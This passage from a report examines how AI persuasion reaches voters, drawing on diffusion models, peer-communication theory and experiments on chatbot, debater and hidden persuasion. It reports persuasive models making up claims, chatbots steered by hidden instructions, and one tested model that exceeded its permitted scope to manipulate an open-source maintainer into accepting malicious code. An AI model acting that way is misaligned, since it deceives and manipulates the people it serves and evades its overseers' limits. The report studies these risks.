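
With R = 1.5 and protection that works half the time, the required share is one third divided by one half, or two thirds of the population. With R = 3 it is four thirds, so the rumor would spread even if everybody had the protection, because each carrier would still convince 1.5 others. Protection that works half the time can't stop a rumor with R above 2.

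The best-studied form of protection is psychological inoculation, or prebunking, which warns people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. *IPSR Model* (Rai, Sharma and Meena, 2025) adds prebunking to a contagion model, with protection that is partial and wears off. In its main example, each spreader initially creates 2.5 new ones, and prebunked people become spreaders at a tenth of the normal rate. By the formula above, two thirds of the population would need prebunking to prevent an outbreak. The paper simulated prebunking 37 percent, which made the outbreak smaller but did not prevent it.

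Maintaining coverage is harder than reaching it. In the same example, prebunking reaches unprotected people at a rate of 1 percent per unit of time, and protected people forget it at a rate of 2 percent. The campaign would never keep more than a third of the population protected, even without a rumor.

*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*, by Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), describes a more detailed simulation. Its citizens judge how credible a source is, look for signs of manipulation, update their beliefs, decide what to share and cut ties with peers they no longer believe. A biased broadcaster tries to pull them away from the truth. Training makes citizens better at spotting manipulation, but the effect starts to fade after two rounds and is gone after about six unless someone renews it.

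In the model, training 60 percent of citizens at the start protected citizens' beliefs better than training 20 percent on each of three occasions. Both schedules eventually left citizens about equally good at spotting manipulation, but many in the later groups had already made up their minds and surrounded themselves with people who agreed before they were trained. Training rarely led citizens to reject accurate information. Pilditch and colleagues call the 60 percent figure "probably optimistic" and present the result as a proof in principle.

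Both simulations depend on how well inoculation works on real people. The title of a 2025 study by Wang, Phillips and colleagues, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, is a reason for caution. If inoculation blocked only one attempt in ten, even inoculating everyone would not stop a rumor with R above about 1.1.

### When listeners compare notes

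In all of these models, talk spreads the persuader's influence to people the persuader didn't reach directly. Talk can also expose a persuader who tells different people different things. In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) asked which effect is stronger when listeners can see the messages their contacts received.

In one example, a company needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its software. Clients think the software has a one-in-three chance of being good, and they adopt it if a message raises that chance to at least one half. The company commits in advance to a rule for sending private recommendations, and the clients know the rule.

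If the clients never talk, the company's best rule is to recommend the software to all nine when it is good. When it is bad, the company recommends it to five randomly chosen clients with probability 0.9, and to nobody otherwise. For any one client, the probability that the software is good and recommended to them is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the probability that it is bad and recommended to them is 2/3 × 0.9 × 5/9, which is also 1/3. A client who gets a recommendation therefore sees even odds that the software is good, and adopts it. The company gets its five clients 14 times out of 15.

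If all nine compare messages, it can no longer single out five of them, and its best strategy is to recommend bad software to everybody half the time. Its success rate falls to 2/3, which is still twice the rate at which the software is good.

Partial communication protects the clients less reliably. If eight of the clients talk in pairs, the company succeeds 8 times out of 9. If all nine sit in a circle and each compares messages with two neighbors, they talk more than the pairs do, but the company is back to succeeding 14 times out of 15. Members of a pair see exactly the same messages and so act alike, which makes it hard for the company to win exactly five clients. In the circle, no client sees everything that a neighbor sees, so the company has room to tailor its messages. According to *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021), many natural networks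 have this property, and a persuader does as well in them as if nobody talked at all.

The same logic applies to echo chambers. When people talk only within closed groups, each group acts as a bloc, which limits the persuader. Adding certain links between the groups can restore the persuader's full power, and the listeners then make the wrong choice more often. Kerman and colleagues point out that a platform's suggestions of people to follow could create such links.

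The persuader in this theory knows the whole network and faces no rival, which makes it stronger than most real campaigns. Its listeners are also unusually good at drawing inferences. In the example, every client gets a message, so nobody has opted out. Still, the theory suggests a remedy that no client could arrange alone, a rule requiring the company to publish all its messages. The rule would have the same effect as getting all nine clients to talk to each other, cutting the company's success rate from 93 percent to 67 percent.

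### Several sources, distrust and forgetting

The contagion model assumes that one contact with a believer is enough to pass on a belief. That may be true of simple news, but people often want to hear a surprising or risky claim from several others before they accept it, which sociologists call complex contagion. Suppose the voter has six close contacts, each with a 1 percent chance of believing the rumor. The chance that at least one believes it is about 6 percent, but the chance that at least two do is only about 0.15 percent. A rare belief that needs two sources will usually die out, even if a simple contagion model predicts that it will spread.

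A widely used chatbot weakens that safeguard. If it raises the share of believers among her contacts to 10 percent, the chance that at least two believe the rumor rises to about 11 percent. Those contacts would seem to confirm each other, although they got the claim from the same system.

People also discount sources they distrust. The citizens in the simulation by Pilditch and colleagues dismiss such sources outright, and Poojary and Berry's buyers discount every purchase that might be fake. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, the voter gives her brother-in-law's opinion the same weight no matter how strange it becomes. But distrusting chatbots doesn't help her when she hears the claim from her brother-in-law. Only field experiments can show how much people like him pass on.

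Finally, persuasion wears off, including persuasion by AI, and DeGroot's model leaves this out. Suppose that in the first example both people also lose 10 percent of their shift in every round. The voter then peaks at 3.8 points in the third round instead of rising to 6, and after 18 rounds less than 1 point is left. But if the referendum falls in the third round, she votes when she is furthest from her original opinion.

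## Experiments in which people are paid to talk with a persuasive AI

Averaging and contagion models start from the assumption that the chatbot has already persuaded someone. In the water town example, the brother-in-law starts out 10 points closer to selling, and the models are used to calculate what happens next. Experiments can test whether one conversation can really move somebody 10 points.

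Most of these experiments work like the invented one with 200 residents. Researchers recruit people online, pay them for their time and randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral chat. Participants give ratings before and after the chat.

Because participants are randomly assigned to hear the AI's arguments or not, these experiments give a better idea of what a person avoids by opting out than a comparison of chatbot users with non-users, who differ in many other ways.

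### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it wrote.

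Bigger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them mattered more. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers attributed this difference to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

They also did their own post-training, using more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift that freely available models produced without it, but only about 0.6 points to the shift produced by commercial models. With the reward model, a small model of 8 billion parameters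 became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so a determined campaign could still use one if a rule bound only the large AI companies.

Personalization made much less difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some conditions nine further facts such as age and political party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Smaller studies had not detected this gain. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference either.

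By these figures, switching off a chatbot's memory would remove only about a twentieth of its persuasive effect. But a company that has stored years of a person's messages knows more than nine facts about them, so personalization could add more outside a survey.

The number of fact-checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

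Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts making claims up. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

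The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. A campaign that cares only about winning could therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to.

### Candidates and ballot measures

People hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies, and chatbots move those views less. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. The AI was more persuasive when it discussed policies rather than personality, and with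 people who had opposed its candidate.

Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced larger shifts. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in many cases opposition voters moved by 10 points or more. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Support among skeptics of the measure rose by nearly 15 points, according to *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025).

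The water referendum looks more like the Massachusetts measure than the race between Harris and Trump. Few residents will have a settled opinion on who should own the pipes, and in Lin's experiments the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. In the hypothetical electorate of a million, where 40 percent of voters talk to the chatbot, the measure passes only if the chatbot's effect is more than 2.5 points. If changes in ratings translate into votes, the result for the presidential race is close to that threshold and the Massachusetts result is well above it.

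Across countries and models, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. Two campaigns using the same software may therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI

A 10-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of opinion, each participant discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

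| Persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least a semifinal at a major international competition, plus 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
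| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returning debaters, after 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The AI was more persuasive than the elite debaters by 4.6 points, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the best of them won £1,000. The coaching tool then let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

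A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness for both humans and AI systems, which suggests that the AI is more persuasive mainly because it presents more material.

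A legislature could in principle require campaign chatbots to be slowed down in the same way, but one voter cannot slow down a system that texts her neighbors. The requirement would only partly solve the problem, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

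People were also very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The researchers asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and an automated fact-check was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and left people feeling that they had learned just as much. Chatbot users therefore have little protection if they rely on their own sense of when they are being misled. They would have to look the claims up, and few people will do that for 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour.

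In the last experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Afterwards they could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

### What remains after ten months

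In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion studies rated the same proposals. Most had had their conversations about ten months earlier, and some only five. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI or a canvasser about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more than the control group when they received a new bonus four and a half months later.

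Much of the fading seems to happen early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained.

A person who had one of these conversations last winter therefore holds nearly the same opinion today as someone who avoided it. That is some comfort to people who abstain, but the timing of a vote matters. In the million-voter example, an effect of 1.9 points among 40 percent of voters would not pass the measure, while 12.9 points would pass it easily. A campaign that reached voters in the last week before the vote would get most of the larger effect, and the result would stand long after the effect had faded.

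Small lasting effects might also add up, because people talk to chatbots many times. An experiment with a single conversation can't show whether a tenth conversation on the same subject would restore the persuasion that had faded, persuade people further, or have no effect.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

Voters already see political advertising, so AI persuasion adds to the problem mainly where it persuades more than advertisements do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The control group watched an unrelated video. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy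 by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

On a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. That gives 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots, but the comparison is weaker because the two groups didn't take part in the same experiment.

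Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time with people. The typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while a video lasts a minute at most. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never agree to a conversation.

The size of the advertisement's effect is a reason to be cautious about all these numbers. Vargiu and Nai's realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is less than 1 percentage point, yet one short video in this survey moved support by more than 13. Participants were paid to watch the video, and were asked immediately afterward about a policy rather than a candidate. The chatbots' 20-point effect was measured under the same favorable conditions and is probably inflated to a similar degree. The comparison between the video and the chatbots is still useful because those conditions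 applied to both.

A second experiment, in November 2025, found clear differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude and Grok were more persuasive when told to use information, but GPT-5 was much less persuasive, moving support by 11.0 points compared with 20.4 when simply told to persuade. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were associated with larger shifts. The experiment didn't randomize these features, so the pattern may reflect how receptive people already were.

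### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, UK adults talked to an AI for roughly seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as a signer, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates and click to sign. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

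In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign it. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for an instruction that combined all the techniques.

Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An AI might therefore change the result of a referendum without changing anybody's mind, by getting more of one side's supporters to vote, and surveys of attitudes would not detect this. However, the experiments did not measure turnout, and going to a polling station takes more effort than signing a petition.

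### Choosing to talk, hearing both sides and passing it on

All these participants were paid to take part. They continued past the minimum two exchanges, which suggests that people don't find such conversations tedious once they have begun, but this is little evidence of how many people would begin one. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In ordinary life, a person who gets that warning can leave the conversation.

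This is why Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that persuasive ability will easily become influence. He is partly right. If only 5 percent of voters had one of these conversations, even a 13-point shift in their votes would add less than 1 point to total support. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the amount of persuasive material people see varies far more than the persuasiveness of the messages.

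Averages can also hide people who resist. Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some of the most committed believers dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." Dismissing the chatbot was a defense of sorts, though in this case it protected false beliefs.

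The effect of competition is also uncertain, because in these designs each person hears one side of an issue from one persuader. In Lin's experiment, each voter talked with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. If rival campaigns used the strongest and weakest models in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, and one effect subtracted from the other, the side with the stronger model would keep an advantage of about 7 points among people who talked to both. It is unclear whether the effects would subtract. A voter who has heard two well-informed cases might settle in the middle, go with whichever came last, or give up on the question.

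In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction undid the increase. This is encouraging for remedies that offer people another view after an AI has persuaded them, but such remedies depend on somebody knowing what the AI said, which is difficult when the conversation was private.

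Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts after the conversation. Those whom the AI had argued out of the theory wrote much more accurate posts, while arguing for it had little effect on what people wrote. If that holds outside the experiment, an AI's corrections may spread further than its falsehoods, and contagion models that give both the same chance of spreading are too pessimistic.

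A mock post is very different from a conversation over dinner, though. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and random laypeople among them still had an effect of 4.7 points. The brother-in-law won't remember 37 claims and isn't competing for a bonus, but the voter knows and trusts him, so he may need only one figure about water bills.

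## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

Outside paid experiments, a persuader first has to get a conversation started. As in the million-voter example, the influence on a whole population is a product:

influence = exposure × effect per exposure

A passing remark that moves people 1 point and reaches 6,000 of the water town's voters therefore shifts average opinion as much as a full conversation that moves them 10 points and reaches 600. The rule also limits what a person can gain by opting out, because she avoids only the exposure she would otherwise have had.

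### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change opinions could be far more discreet. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well discreet persuasion works.

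Researchers built a chatbot platform with web search and a voice mode, and invited almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

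In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

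The researchers chose basic income to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, taxes or automation. Even so, after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

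In many of the mentions, the chatbot did little to argue its assigned side. When it was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Only 44 percent of the group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
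| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (interval 16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. The estimate of 0.034 passes the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but its 95 percent interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up. This is only weak evidence against small effects accumulating, because the average participant saw basic income mentioned in only two or three conversations.

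### Why the effect was small even among people who heard the argument

Low exposure explains only part of the result. Assignment to the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard the argument because of the assignment, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

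Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief aside in a conversation about something else persuades people less than a sustained, fact-filled argument. They also used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (1.87 against 0.78), but their opinions moved no further.

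Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect in the open conversation. People ended up in that group because of what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a separate experiment, the two models behind the platform, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, each shifted views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a single conversation, so the chatbot's abilities were not the obstacle.

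Hiding the chatbot's instructions didn't prevent it from changing opinions. In a pilot before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, a hidden instruction told it to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the other half, it gave both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was still 0.10 after three weeks, but by nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the pilot were assigned to raise the subject, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for it to come up.

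Hidden persuasion therefore has its best chance on subjects that users bring up anyway. A company that sells kitchen filters, for example, has an ideal opening when someone asks a chatbot which one to buy.

### What users noticed, and which way the limits cut

People in the stealth group noticed a little. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The average would rise by 0.13 if about one person in eight gave a rating one point higher and nobody else changed theirs, so most users may have noticed nothing.

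Velez and colleagues infer that a company that pushed harder would risk driving users away. At this dose, the stealth group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay. Outside audits may be a more dependable safeguard than the risk of losing users. Hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask it the same questions every month and look for changes, which no single user is likely to do.

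Some aspects of the study's design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Participants had few fixed opinions on basic income and were paid to talk to the chatbot, and the researchers added features to steer them toward economics. Other aspects probably made persuasion harder. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions. The effect could be larger if a company trained the model itself to persuade or fed it biased sources.

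The result suggests that giving up chatbots would spare a person very little political persuasion, provided the company keeps its aims hidden and she doesn't bring up politics herself.

### How often people ask chatbots about politics

People seldom talk to chatbots about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. About 0.01 percent were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7 percent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

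If each of the 6,000 chatbot users in the water town has ten conversations a week, the September rates imply that about 306 of those conversations would be about elections or voting, and that six users would ask how to vote.

Conversations about elections rise sharply at the end of a campaign. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). At that rate, the town's users would have more than 400 such conversations that day. In 2024, the share was just over 1 percent in the weeks around the vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, though that figure also covered use of Claude through other companies' software. Because the effects of persuasion fade, a biased chatbot could do the most damage in the last days before a vote.

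Most people asked Claude for information, such as how to register to vote or where a candidate stood, but Anthropic found that they were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures. Residents facing a referendum on a water company would probably ask for advice more often than the September average.

Some voters already ask chatbots for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. She had asked for the advice and told the chatbot her goal, so this looks more like consulting a knowledgeable friend than being the target of a campaign.

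Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise concludes that users get information from Claude rather than recommendations. That information could still persuade them, because the most persuasive chatbots in the paid experiments worked by supplying information.

These figures mostly describe one company's users. Surveys by Epoch AI, a research organization, found that only about 4 percent of US adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026, and users of more popular chatbots may behave differently.

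### What reaches a person who never opens a chatbot

The eight-week experiment enrolled only people who used a chatbot, so it can't show what AI persuasion reaches everyone else. The voter in the water town may meet it in several other places, and it is much easier to refuse in some than in others.

Advertising inside chatbots is the easiest form of AI persuasion to refuse, because it reaches only people who use chatbots. The same is true of sales pitches inside ordinary answers, which an ad-free subscription doesn't remove. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases. People who don't use chatbots avoid both the ads and the pitches, unless someone passes on what a chatbot said.

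Hackenburg and colleagues cite a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, published by a company called Convos, as one example of AI holding two-way text conversations with voters. A voter can't stop a campaign's first message, but she can ignore it or block the number. Either choice prevents the kind of conversation, several turns long, that produced the large effects in the paid experiments.

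In search results, she can scroll past the AI summary, although most people read it. A summary usually isn't meant to persuade, but it may repeat material that is. Velez and colleagues mention a growing concern about "generative engine optimization", the practice of shaping online material so that AI systems pick it up. If the buyer's campaign managed this, she could read its case for the sale in what looked like a neutral answer.

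Social media exposes people to AI text even if they never use a chatbot. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes social media and messaging platforms as the places where most people encounter AI content. Some of that content is openly labeled. Users on X ask Grok during public arguments whether a claim is true, and everyone who reads the thread sees the reply. Other posts have no indication of who or what wrote them. People can avoid all of this only by leaving the platform.

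She has even less choice about political commercials and news stories. AI-made campaign videos run alongside other commercials, and she would have to give up the programs around them to be sure of missing them. If a newspaper doesn't disclose that it used AI to draft part of an article, she can't tell which part to skip. The damage from any one item is probably small. Velez and colleagues compare the small effect of their hidden chatbot to that of campaign advertisements, which earlier research found to have little effect on how much voters like a candidate. AI may matter more here by making advertisements cheap to produce than by making each one more convincing.

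Covert operations are the hardest to refuse because they depend on the target not recognizing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. It also describes an incident during the institute's own testing, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Avoiding chatbots would not have protected the maintainer or the people who would have run the code.

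Usage data are a poor measure of how many people such operations reach. Anthropic found that about 0.002 percent of the conversations in its September sample, or about five in 250,000, broke its rules on election integrity. But a single request can produce a post that thousands of people read, and an operator who runs an open model on a private computer doesn't appear in any company's figures.

The voter can therefore refuse long conversations, the strongest kind of AI persuasion, because they need her cooperation. Most of what reaches her without her consent is brief, and the stealth experiment suggests that brief exposure has little effect. She may see a lot of it, though, and nobody yet knows how much it adds to what she would have seen anyway, since an AI-written text may replace one from a volunteer. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on how often AI persuasion replaces other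 persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

Campaigns might hold back from using AI if voters punished them for it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they considered very important. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

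In both countries, people judged contact through AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to hold their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organization behind it. An open intention to persuade led to similarly negative reactions, whether the persuader was a human or an AI. But using AI did not consistently make people less willing to take part, so disapproval may not keep them out of these conversations.

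Participants judged a description rather than a conversation they had had, and the description told them plainly that they would be talking to an AI. A campaign that hides its use of AI avoids the penalty until someone finds out, so without disclosure rules the penalty mainly restrains campaigns that are honest about using AI.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect most people to encounter AI persuasion through news coverage rather than directly. Someone who has opted out but reads that campaigns are using chatbots to persuade voters may trust all campaigns less, including those that don't use them. That loss of trust would leave her worse off even if the chatbots had changed nobody's mind.

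### The case against alarm

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks a loss of public trust is a more serious danger than persuasion itself. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organizations could damage confidence in all of them. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, democracy suffers even if the belief is wrong.

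He expects AI persuasion to have a limited effect on elections because political views are hard to change, people are skeptical of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. He also expects people to discount what chatbots say when they disagree with it, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they dislike. He sees a similar scare in the one about Cambridge Analytica, the firm that critics accused of swaying votes in 2016 with messages tailored to individual voters. He writes that later research largely debunked the claims about that technique's effectiveness.

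Simon was still doubtful in September 2026, after the results on expert persuaders had appeared, and others have reached similar conclusions. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to this technology, so its results should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI probably doesn't yet outdo professionals outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know.

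The eight-week experiment supports Simon on the main point, since persuasive conversations were rare even though the researchers made an effort to produce them. The absence of visible cases is weaker evidence. If AI had moved millions of votes by 10 points, somebody would probably have noticed. A shift of 1 point among chatbot users would be very hard to detect in election results, which move by more than that for many other reasons.

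A shift that small can still decide a close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose hidden persuasion switches 1 percent of the water town's 6,000 chatbot users, or 60 people, from no to yes. If the sale would otherwise have lost by 5,100 votes to 4,900, it still loses, by 5,040 to 4,960. If it would have lost by 5,050 to 4,950, it now passes by 5,010 to 4,990. The interval around the 1-point estimate extends up to 3.7 points, or 222 people, which would be enough to pass the sale even in the first case, by 5,122 to 4,878.

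This assumes that a company pushing everyone toward the sale would be as persuasive as a chatbot that argued against each person's own view. That may overstate the company's effect, since residents who already favor the sale can't be won over. But Simon's reasons for calm are also weaker in a town like this than in a presidential election, because residents with few settled views hear fewer competing messages and may be more likely to ask a chatbot how to vote.

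## Tests of labels, warnings and other personal defenses

Residents who ask a chatbot how to vote on the water company haven't opted out, but they can still try to protect themselves by looking for a label, reading a warning beforehand or running a second AI to monitor the first. Researchers usually provide these defenses moments before participants need them, so the defenses probably work better in tests than they would in ordinary life.

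### Labels on AI-written text

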